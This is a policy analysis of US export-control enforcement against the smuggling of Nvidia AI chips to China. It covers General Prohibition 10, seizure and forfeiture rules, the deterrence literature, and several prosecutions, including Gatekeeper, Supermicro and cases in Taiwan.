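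BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs of diversion. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a delivery address at a law office or shipping company, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. A seller who ignored several of these would struggle to claim later that it didn't know the chips were being diverted.

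### Holding, repairing and hosting

BIS's General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, finance, transport or service an item that they know was exported illegally. The Export Control Reform Act contains a nearly identical ban, so a wilful breach can lead to 20 years in prison. The ban also applies to foreigners, although American officials may have no way to enforce it against them.

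A buyer can break this rule long after an honest purchase. Suppose a cloud company in Jakarta buys a used server in good faith and then receives convincing evidence that its first owner exported it illegally. From that point, the company breaks the rule if it uses the server or even stores it switched off.

BIS's *Part 764* lets the company report the violation and ask for permission to keep using the server. To send the server back to the United States, the company only has to notify BIS. Sending it to a collection centre in another country would generally need permission, and any buyback should be designed with that in mind. Permission covers future dealings and doesn't excuse past violations.

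A technician who repairs a server he knows was exported illegally is servicing it, so the rule clearly applies. A data centre that rents space to the server's owner is probably storing it, and a customer who runs programs on it is using it. Liability in each case depends on knowledge, which a landlord who sees only a locked cabinet may lack.

The rule is less clear for companies that supply software or parts from a distance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) reports that BIS officials, discussing Huawei's AI chips, said they would treat a software update as servicing a chip if the software supports the chip's use. They also said the ban would cover supplying a component that another company builds into a server with one of these chips. Lichtenbaum, a former senior Commerce Department official, doubts the legal basis for this, since the supplier arguably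 does nothing to the illegal chip. If BIS is right, the same reasoning could apply to a company that knowingly sends updates to a diverted Nvidia chip.

BIS traditionally applied the rule mostly to companies that had reported their own violations. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it began to publish lists of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of export rules, so anyone who serviced a listed aircraft could no longer easily claim ignorance. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* extended this approach to entire Huawei chip models, warning that using them could break the rule. It made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test its capabilities.

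BIS could similarly publish the serial numbers of diverted Nvidia chips. This would put repairers, data centres and second-hand dealers on notice, making stolen or smuggled servers harder to maintain and resell. A list of models wouldn't work, because many people own H100s lawfully.

Even so, General Prohibition 10 covers a chip only if someone has broken an export rule in connection with it, or is about to. It doesn't apply to chips that an American company buys lawfully at home and keeps there. BIS's regulations once banned possessing certain controlled goods with intent to export them illegally, but BIS now marks that paragraph "Reserved". Punishing undeclared possession alone would require a new law.

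### From seizure to forfeiture

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS officers detain and seize controlled goods, and other federal agencies have similar powers. A seizure gives the government only custody of the goods. The government can then seek forfeiture through a civil case or as part of a criminal sentence.

A civil forfeiture case is a claim against the property itself, so it needs no conviction and can go ahead even if the smuggler has fled. Under the general federal rules, the agency usually has 60 days after a seizure to notify anyone known to have an interest in the chips. An owner who wants them back must file a claim by the date in the notice, which must be at least 35 days after the agency mails it. If nobody files a claim and the property is worth no more than $500,000, the agency can usually take ownership without going to court. Two eight-chip servers at $300,000 each would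 exceed that limit.

If someone files a claim, the government generally has 90 days to take the matter to court or return the chips. It must show that the chips were more likely than not involved in a violation. Owners can keep the chips by proving that they didn't know about the violation, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. This defence doesn't apply if the government uses a separate 1917 law on illegal exports, which BIS lists among the grounds for forfeiture. In that case, an innocent owner may have to ask officials to use their discretion to return the chips.

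Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction or guilty plea. Under the Export Control Reform Act, it covers the exported goods, property the defendant used in the crime, and the gross proceeds. The judge first issues a preliminary order, and the government publishes a notice. Other people then have 30 days to claim the property. They must show that they had a better right to it when the crime took place, or that they later bought it without reason to suspect a problem. The judge decides these claims before making the order final.

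If the chips are already in China, an American court can order their forfeiture but can't collect them. It can instead take other property of equal value from the defendant, which removes the profit from the crime but leaves the computing capacity in China.

Once it owns the hardware, the government can sell it, keep it for official use or destroy it. Selling to an approved buyer brings in the most money, but delay lowers the price. A $300,000 server written off over five years loses about $5,000 in value each month. Judges can therefore order an early sale and hold the money until the case ends. Investigators would first need to record the serial numbers and any other evidence that the defence might dispute.

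### What a possession offence would need

A law against possessing undeclared chips would need a size threshold. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would cover two ordinary servers, worth about $600,000. The November 2026 rental rule starts at roughly 760 H100s. BIS tells exporters in its guidance to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s. A university with 64 H100s would have to declare them only under the 16-chip limit. Whatever the threshold, the law should measure total computing capacity and count everything under common control. Otherwise a holder could divide one cluster among several companies to stay below it.

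The law would also have to specify what holders must know. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove that a person charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun knew about the features that made it one. By analogy, they should have to prove that a defendant knew roughly how much computing capacity he controlled. It also matters whether the defendant knew about the duty to declare. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the police because she had no reason to know that she had to. Cloud companies would probably follow changes in chip law, but a small laboratory with three old servers might not, so the government could write to known buyers before enforcing the rule.

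A grace period would give existing holders time to comply. BIS used one when the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in 2004. People could use or service less sensitive goods that others had illegally sent there, as long as they reported what they knew about how the goods had arrived. They had to report within 90 days of first dealing with an item. More sensitive goods still needed a licence, and people who had taken part in the original illegal export couldn't use the scheme. A chip law could likewise distinguish smugglers from people who later bought the smuggled servers.

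A duty to declare smuggled chips could force an individual to confess to a crime, so protecting people who report themselves is partly a constitutional question. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the right against self-incrimination was a full defence for a man charged with possessing an unregistered firearm. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of past crimes, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. Companies don't have this right, but a chip law would probably need a similar safeguard for individual owners.

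BIS's current disclosure scheme offers much weaker protection. Reporting a violation can reduce a civil penalty, but only if the report arrives before the government learns of the violation and starts an inquiry. For serious violations, a full account is due within 180 days, and BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. BIS can still refer the case to prosecutors, who sometimes show leniency. In April 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the Universities Space Research Association, which had reported illegal exports by a former employee, according to Mondaq's *Voluntary Disclosure of Export Control Violations Is Critical for Settling Criminal Liability*. The employee had already pleaded guilty.

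A holder of diverted chips would want more certainty than that. One solution would be to guarantee immunity for late declaration and past possession, but still allow the prosecution of people who organised the smuggling. This would probably persuade good-faith buyers to come forward. Smugglers with unsold stock would have less reason to do so.

### Longer sentences or better detection?

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treats crime as a decision about risk. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the chance of being punished multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 20% chance of 5 years both average one year. If offenders considered only the average, the two would deter them equally.

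Research on offenders suggests that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of studies on policing and prison. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), by David Lee and Justin McCrary, found a similar pattern among young offenders in Florida. Punishments become much harsher at 18, but offending fell by only about 2% at that age. One explanation is that people give little weight to years of prison far in the future, especially if they don't expect to get caught.

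Most of this evidence concerns street crime. Chip smugglers are usually older, plan for months and weigh the risks against the profits, so long sentences may affect them more than they affect teenagers in Florida. But raising the maximum from 20 years to 30 might change very little, because the usual starting point is already far below 20 years. For a first-time offender who evades national security export controls, the federal sentencing guidelines suggest about 63 to 78 months before adjustments.

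Fines are limited by how often violators are caught and how much they can pay. Suppose BIS could collect the full $600,000 for an illegally exported $300,000 server. If it caught a quarter of violators, which is Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of the trade that investigators detect, the expected fine would be $150,000, and any sale with a larger profit would still be worthwhile financially. Doubling either the fine or the detection rate would raise the expected fine to $300,000. But a front company with $50,000 in the bank couldn't pay the larger fine, while better detection might still stop its next shipment.

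Established companies have more to lose than front companies, including their reputation and access to American goods. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, had more consistent effects than any one measure alone. This supports checking server builders and large resellers more often, backed by the threat of a denial order, but it is weaker evidence about how to deter front companies.

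Foreign buyers are harder to deter because they are unlikely to go to prison in America if they stay at home. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive. They allege that he used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Such charges can make travel risky for executives, even if China refuses to hand them over.

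Large foreign companies can withstand a prosecution for years. A jury convicted Huawei of fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets in November 2026, about eight years after its chief financial officer was arrested in Canada. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) describes how Huawei became a major supplier of AI chips in China during that time. A Chinese data centre that pays for smuggled servers in advance may worry more about losing the shipment than about being prosecuted. Officers in the United States or a transit country can seize the shipment without arresting the buyer.

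## What have American raids and seizures recovered, and at what cost?

American officers have intercepted AI chips in domestic warehouses and on their way out of the country, but there is no evidence in any of the main cases that they recovered one from a user in China. The largest known seizure, in Operation Gatekeeper, was of more than $50 million in hardware and cash. If all of that had been chips at $30,000 each, it would be about 1,700 chips, or 1.2% of the number Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers moved into China in 2024.

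Most of the details are still prosecutors' allegations. Two men, Alan Hao Hsu in the Gatekeeper case and Ting-Wei Sun in the Supermicro case, have pleaded guilty.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu owned Hao Global, a company near Houston. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department. They falsified the shipping papers to disguise the goods and their recipients.

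The US attorney in Houston called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The Wire China used court documents to trace how Hao Global paid for one order. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired it $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards. The deposit was less than 3% of the price, and the order covered 2,400 chips if each board held eight.

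Prosecutors charged two more men over related shipments. Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries, who told the sellers that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

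When prosecutors announced the case, they didn't say what had first alerted them. They said federal officers had detained some of the equipment, and that Yuan then led discussions about what story his company could tell to get it back. Detaining the shipment therefore gave investigators new evidence as well as hardware, because people who had kept quiet now had to explain who the customer was.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. He agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News. Officers arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. Prosecutors made the whole case public on 8 December, the same day President Trump announced he would allow licensed H200 sales to China.

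A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026. A December 2026 EconoTimes article, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, mentions judgments in the five prosecutions it covers and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't say which defendants they concern.

It is also unclear how much of the $160 million reached China. The Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports, while CyberScoop reports from the plea agreement that Hao Global sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses. Subtracting the $50 million seizure wouldn't show how much arrived, because that figure covers the whole operation and may include goods from Gong's or Yuan's networks.

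### The Tampa case

Janford Realtor, the front company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used it to buy chips from several sources, including an Alabama electronics company owned by another defendant, Brian Raymond. The group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025. He may have done so because a property firm buying AI chips looked odd.

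The indictment describes four exports. The group sent 400 A100s to China in the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. They charged four people in November 2025, about ten months after the last A100s left.

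Counting chips understates how much computing capacity officers stopped. The A100 is the model before the H100 and has a little under a third of its computing capacity, so the 400 A100s that got through equal about 126 H100s. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, officers stopped 130 chips of the H100's class. They would then have kept about half of the group's total computing capacity out of China, even though three-quarters of the chips arrived.

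According to FOX 13, prosecutors said some of the parts were "recovered". These appear to be the chips from the two failed exports. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that any of the 400 A100s were recovered.

### An order that two companies stopped

A case in Georgia shows that sellers can keep chips from reaching China without a seizure. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023. He claimed to represent a company in Thailand and signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China.

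In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million towards the order. When the seller scheduled a compliance review, English asked it to copy in his two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. It called this "odd" and reminded them of the restrictions. In February the chip's manufacturer tried and failed to verify the Thai user. The sale fell through, and so did an order for another 500 servers that English placed in April for a second Thai company.

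If the 600 restricted servers held eight chips each, the two companies kept 4,800 chips from the smugglers, nearly three times the maximum that officers could have seized in Gatekeeper. The checks probably cost very little, but they may not have reduced the number of chips reaching China, because the intended buyers could have found another supplier.

Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. By then, 29 months had passed since the first order.

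### Supermicro and the Lui indictment

The Supermicro case involves much larger quantities. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a firm in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped many of them from the United States to Taiwan and then to the firm. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

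The firm bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 1,700 servers holding 13,600 chips, or eight times the Gatekeeper maximum. The real number is probably lower because some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

The defendants had prepared for checks on the servers. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the firm's storage sites, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say these were the dummies. That December, security cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. The footage is strong evidence against them, but by then the inspectors could not have recovered the real servers from that warehouse.

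Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026 without mentioning any seizure of servers. Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement that requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask, and he remains under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027, according to EconoTimes. Two accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027.

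Prosecutors added Shuwei Shao and the Megaspeed orders to this case in December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors told reporters that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times. Shao and Chang are at large.

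On 1 October 2026, officers arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Dennis says that the servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, and that $176 million moved through wire payments. At the same server price, $300 million would buy about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. If so, any attempt to recover them would mean asking that government for help.

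### Results so far

The table covers the four main cases and the one in Georgia. The values aren't strictly comparable because some include attempted exports and others count only goods that prosecutors say arrived.

| Case | How it came to light | What left the country | What officers seized or stopped | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Not announced; officers detained some of the equipment | An unknown part of at least $160 million in H100s and H200s | More than $50 million in hardware and cash, by December 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, with Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026; prosecutors charged Gong and Yuan |
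| Tampa | Not announced; officers stopped two exports | 400 A100s | Ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s, by November 2025 | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Georgia | The seller and chip manufacturer questioned an order in early 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
| Supermicro | Not announced; defendants used dummy servers in two inspections | At least $510 million in servers | No server seizure announced with the March 2026 charges | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are at large |
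| Lui | Not established | More than $300 million in servers | Not established | Prosecutors charged Lui in October 2026 |

Every chip that officers are known to have stopped was still in the supply chain. In Gatekeeper, they detained equipment before the customer received it. In Tampa, prosecutors describe the H200s as goods that the defendants intended to export. Both were interdictions, so the buyers lost chips they were waiting for but kept any computing capacity they already had. The evidence is incomplete for Lui and for the newest charges in the Supermicro case. Investigators may keep some operations secret, although an American agency that had brought servers back from China would have good reason to publicise it.

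### How small a share the seizures are

The seizure's share of the trade is *V*(1 − *c*)/(*pN*), where *V* is the value of everything officers seized, *c* is the fraction of it that was cash, *p* is the price of a chip, and *N* is the number of chips smuggled. The 1.2% figure assumes $50 million seized, no cash, $30,000 a chip and 140,000 chips. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following range.

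| Assumption | Chips seized | Share of 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No cash, $30,000 a chip, 140,000 smuggled | 1,700 | 1.2% |
| Half the seizure was cash | 830 | 0.6% |
| Chips cost $23,200 each | 2,200 | 1.5% |
| Smugglers moved only 17,000 chips | 1,700 | 10% |
| Smugglers moved 772,000 chips | 1,700 | 0.2% |

The amount of cash is unknown. The Justice Department's headline refers to more than $50 million in advanced chips, but the text says "Nvidia technologies and cash". The lower price, about $23,200 per chip, comes from Hsu's $55.6 million order with Lenovo for 2,400 chips. That order was for boards rather than finished servers, which cost more per chip. If officers seized finished servers, the estimate would fall to about 1,300 chips.

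The share could also be higher than 1.2%, because the seizure was worth "more than" $50 million and a lower chip price would mean more chips. The estimate covers 2024, but officers may have seized much of the equipment in 2025, since Hsu's exports ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Even so, no plausible correction for price or cash would raise the share to 5%, which it would reach only at the low end of the smuggling estimate.

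Comparing the seizures with estimated smuggling over the whole period to the end of 2025 avoids the mismatch in dates. With Tampa's 130 chips included, the seizures total about 1,800 chips, or 0.4% of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

The seizures are also small compared with the diversions that investigators know about. Epoch AI counts 282,000 H100-equivalents in alleged diversions, more than 150 times the roughly 1,800 chips that officers stopped. Dennis puts the combined value of the Gatekeeper, Tampa, Supermicro and Lui cases at roughly $974 million, about 20 times the value of the Gatekeeper seizure. American investigators have therefore been much better at working out what happened to chips than at stopping them in time.

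### How long the cases take

In the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong, a Commerce Department agent dates the alleged conspiracy from 1 November 2023, 25 months before Gong's arrest. The Tampa conspiracy allegedly ran for 26 months before the arrests. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the Supermicro scheme from around October 2023, about 29 months before anyone was charged.

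These periods run from the start of each alleged scheme, so they overstate how long the investigations took, but they do show how long smugglers could keep working. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the shipments of spring 2025 and the first arrests. If those servers lose value evenly over five years, they will have lost two-fifths of their value by the time Liaw appears in court in May 2027, and their users will have had two years' use of them.

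Investigators sometimes have reasons to delay an arrest. Arresting a broker after the first suspicious shipment may recover those chips but warn everyone else in the network. Watching him for another six months might lead to the people who pay him, but more chips would leave in the meantime. An agency that mainly wanted to keep chips out of China would step in earlier than one that wanted the strongest criminal case, and would probably convict fewer people.

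### What enforcement costs

BIS had a budget of $191 million in the 2024 financial year and asked for $223 million for 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The budget covered all the agency's work, including licensing, writing the control lists and enforcing rules on goods unrelated to AI. It also left out part of the cost of the chip cases, because Homeland Security Investigations, the FBI and the Defense Department's criminal investigators worked on several of them, and the Justice Department paid for the prosecutors.

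No agency publishes what it spends on enforcement for AI chips alone, so the cost per chip can only be estimated by assuming a share of the budget. Dividing all of BIS's 2024 budget by the 1,700 chips gives about $112,000 each, almost four times the price of a new H100. If only 5% of the budget went on chip smuggling, the cost would be about $5,600 each, not counting other agencies' spending. The government could more than cover the second figure by selling the hardware promptly. However, the proceeds normally go into forfeiture funds at the Justice and Treasury Departments, so seizures don't directly pay for BIS investigations.

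A single case costs little compared with the value of the trade it exposes. The Justice Department named five prosecutors in the Supermicro case. If they and 20 investigators worked on it full-time for two years, at $250,000 per person per year including overheads, the total would be $12.5 million. That is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks, so the shortage of trained people probably limits enforcement more than the cost of an investigation does.

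That shortage is worst abroad, where most diversion happens. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer couldn't have regularly visited even the data centres in Malaysia, let alone investigated every reseller. The servers in the Supermicro, Tampa and Lui cases all allegedly passed through the region.

The administration's budget request for the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, includes nearly 300 new agents for the agency, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. According to another Mondaq commentary, the agency is also likely to have more staff overseas, who could carry out end-use checks and work with foreign governments. At the same assumed $250,000 each, 300 agents would cost $75 million a year. To match that cost in hardware, they would have to seize 2,500 chips a year at $30,000 each, well above the Gatekeeper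 maximum, though they would also work on other goods.

The export system needs licensing staff as well as agents, but the first commentary points out that the request offers nothing to reduce the backlog of licence applications. Since November, exporters have needed licences for many more shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil. If BIS hires investigators but not licensing staff, honest buyers there may wait longer for their chips, a burden of enforcement that isn't counted in the BIS budget.

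### Ways to spend the money better

In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* that databases at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) crashed routinely and that its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. It estimated that fairly modest spending on better tools could make the analysts five to ten times as productive. The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar complaint in November 2024 and wanted BIS to use machine learning and commercial data to find anomalies in supply chains. It also noted a House Foreign Affairs Committee proposal to raise money through a modest fee on some licence applications.

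Software could plausibly have helped with some of these cases. A program that compared export filings with company registers might have flagged a property firm shipping AI servers to Malaysia, or a customer in Thailand with no history of buying any. But it would have had no sales reports to search for the chips Hao Global and Janford bought, because nobody has to report a sale inside the United States, and false labels would have hidden the later exports from a simple search for Nvidia products. The estimated five- to tenfold gain is also in analysts' productivity. BIS would not necessarily seize five to ten times as many chips, because someone still has to reach the warehouse before the chips leave.

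Intelligence agencies may know about a shipment earlier. According to an article in Lawfare, BIS receives their information through one-off emails, briefing books and assessments written after a violation. The article criticises this arrangement and proposes putting intelligence specialists inside BIS, which would address the timing problem more directly than extra prosecutors would. But prosecutors often can't use secret intelligence in open court without revealing its source, so it is best suited to stopping a shipment while investigators collect other evidence for the trial.

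*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips. It proposes moving much of the routine work to private auditors, who would verify that chips are still with their declared users. The auditors would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the records and examine a few servers closely.

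The close examination matters because counting the machines didn't expose the dummies in the Supermicro case, but switching on ten at random almost certainly would have. If exporters hire and pay their own auditors, they may prefer ones who find nothing, so BIS would need to inspect a sample of the same sites itself and bar auditors who missed obvious problems.

Of all these approaches, the checks on the Georgia order have the best record for their cost. They took place before the sale, when the seller still had the servers and could refuse to ship them. Their success also depended on the buyer's carelessness. English had a signed certificate and a Thai company to put on the form, and might have succeeded if he had kept Zheng off the email and found someone in Thailand to answer the manufacturer's questions.

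### What a cost per chip leaves out

Spending per chip counts an old A100 and a new B200 equally, although the B200 has many times the computing capacity. It also leaves out the value of information. Hsu and Sun have both agreed to cooperate, and a name from either could lead officers to stop a shipment in another case.

Deterrence is by far the largest omission. If the prosecutions of 2025 led people to abandon 5% of a trade of 140,000 chips a year, that would keep 7,000 chips out of China, about four times the most that officers could have seized in Gatekeeper. None of those chips would appear in a count of seizures. A modest deterrent effect could therefore justify spending that looks wasteful per chip seized.

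The messages in the indictments show little sign of such an effect. According to Fortune (2026), an executive sent Liaw a news article in March 2025 about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. The $510 million in shipments followed that spring. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis, but prosecutors say he carried on.

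In the Georgia case, fear of the authorities affected the defendants' wording more than their conduct. When Kelly drafted a message to possible partners in March 2024, Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because it would attract the government's attention. Kelly replied that he had already told other people similar things. Zheng answered, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence," but prosecutors later quoted the exchange in the case against him.

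These men are a poor sample for measuring deterrence, because indictments cover only people who went ahead. A reseller who read about Hsu's guilty plea and turned down a suspicious order would leave no court record. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how the number of attempts changed after each wave of arrests. They could, for example, count the orders that server builders refuse. Companies like the one in California already have this information, but they have no general duty to report a refused order to BIS.

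## What can be recovered once chips are in another country?

American export rules apply to an Nvidia chip anywhere in the world, but American police have little authority abroad. Once a server is running in Malaysia or China, only the local authorities can lawfully enter the building and take it. Foreign authorities have recovered little so far. Taiwan has kept 56 servers from leaving, Singapore has seized money and other assets, and Indonesian officials who acted on an American request found empty racks.

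### Why an American warrant stops at the border

A state's power to make rules about conduct abroad is much wider than its power to enforce them there. American export rules cover chips made in the United States and, through the foreign direct product rule, many chips made elsewhere with American technology. A Malaysian company that sends an H100 to China without a licence therefore breaks American law, even if no American takes part.

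In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it. Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure reflects this limit. It generally lets a judge issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, and its exceptions for places abroad cover premises such as embassies. FBI agents who took such a warrant to a data centre in Malaysia would have no authority there, and Malaysia could prosecute them if they broke in.

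American courts have more power over records and people than over chips in another country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can make a cloud or email company within American jurisdiction hand over data it stores abroad, which may show where the chips went. In some forfeiture cases, a judge can also order a defendant to bring property back to the United States. That could work on someone who still controls the chips, but a broker who sold them to a data centre in Shenzhen a year ago no longer has them to return.

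### What the United States can do instead

To get a building searched abroad, American prosecutors usually send a request for mutual legal assistance through the Justice Department to the other country's government. That government checks the request against the treaty and local law. If it agrees, its prosecutors obtain a search order and its police carry it out. The United States has mutual legal assistance agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan and China, and governments without one can still choose to help.

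Such agreements often let a government refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty or security. Requests also tend to take months, while a holder can move a rack of servers in a day. If local police confiscate the chips, that country's government normally decides what happens to them. This matters little to the United States as long as the chips aren't resold to the same kind of buyer.

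A successful request for help from another country can give investigators evidence about a declared address without recovering any chips. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, describes a raid on Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary that followed an FBI request for help in tracing chips the company had bought. Officials found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

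Extradition can return a suspect but does not recover the chips. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but not with Taiwan, Indonesia or mainland China, and its agreement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. Most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and fraud can meet this requirement where an export offence would not. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the American charges against Huawei's chief financial officer met it because deceiving a bank is a crime in Canada. The case arose from American sanctions on Iran, but it did not matter that Canada had no equivalent sanctions. By the same reasoning, a broker who lied to a server builder about who the customer was might be extraditable.

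The United States can also restrict a foreign company's trade without another government's help, by adding the company to a BIS blacklist called the Entity List. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one round of additions, aimed mainly at supplies to Russia, that included two companies in Malaysia and one in Singapore. Some of the companies in that round had misled officials during end-use checks. Suppliers needed a licence to send the listed companies any goods covered by American export rules, and in most cases BIS would start from the presumption that it should refuse one.

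A front company can easily ignore a listing or a denial order, but an established data centre operator needs the next generation of chips to keep its customers. Threatening to refuse future sales is therefore most useful against companies that would also be the easiest to find and negotiate with.

Withdrawing repairs and software has a weaker effect. Chips that run around the clock break down, but holders can get them repaired without Nvidia, which says it supports only authorised products. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them handling up to 500 a month. Software already installed also keeps working after the supplier stops sending updates. Losing later fixes and improvements may shorten the chip's useful life, but it gives the holder no reason to hand the chip in.

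### Taiwan

Taiwan has carried out the most active investigation outside the United States. In June 2026, it did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung therefore had to use more general offences.

At the end of June, Taiwanese authorities raided the offices of Supermicro and two affiliated companies. *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a widening of the island's first crackdown on AI chip smuggling. The authorities were investigating four Supermicro employees for falsifying documents and breach of trust, according to a person quoted in *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). A court allowed them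 to detain two of the four, and the other two got bail but couldn't leave Taiwan. Supermicro objected to the word "raid", saying that it was not a target and had been helping the authorities for months.

The reported search of Nvidia's Taipei office came a few weeks later. Prosecutors said they had searched the home and workplace of a suspect surnamed Chang on 24 July, but didn't say where he worked. Local media identified him as an Nvidia employee, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026). In August, prosecutors charged an Nvidia manager with the same surname, which makes it likely that the workplace was an Nvidia office. (Ruei-Tsang Chang, whom American prosecutors want in their own Supermicro case, worked for Supermicro.)

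The August indictment gives an unusually clear account of what got through. According to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), the case involved 130 servers with B300s, a late model of Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

| Route or outcome | Servers |
|---|---|
| Reached China through Indonesia | 50 |
| Reached China directly | 16 |
| Reached China through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 |
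| Stopped, and still in Taiwan | 56 |

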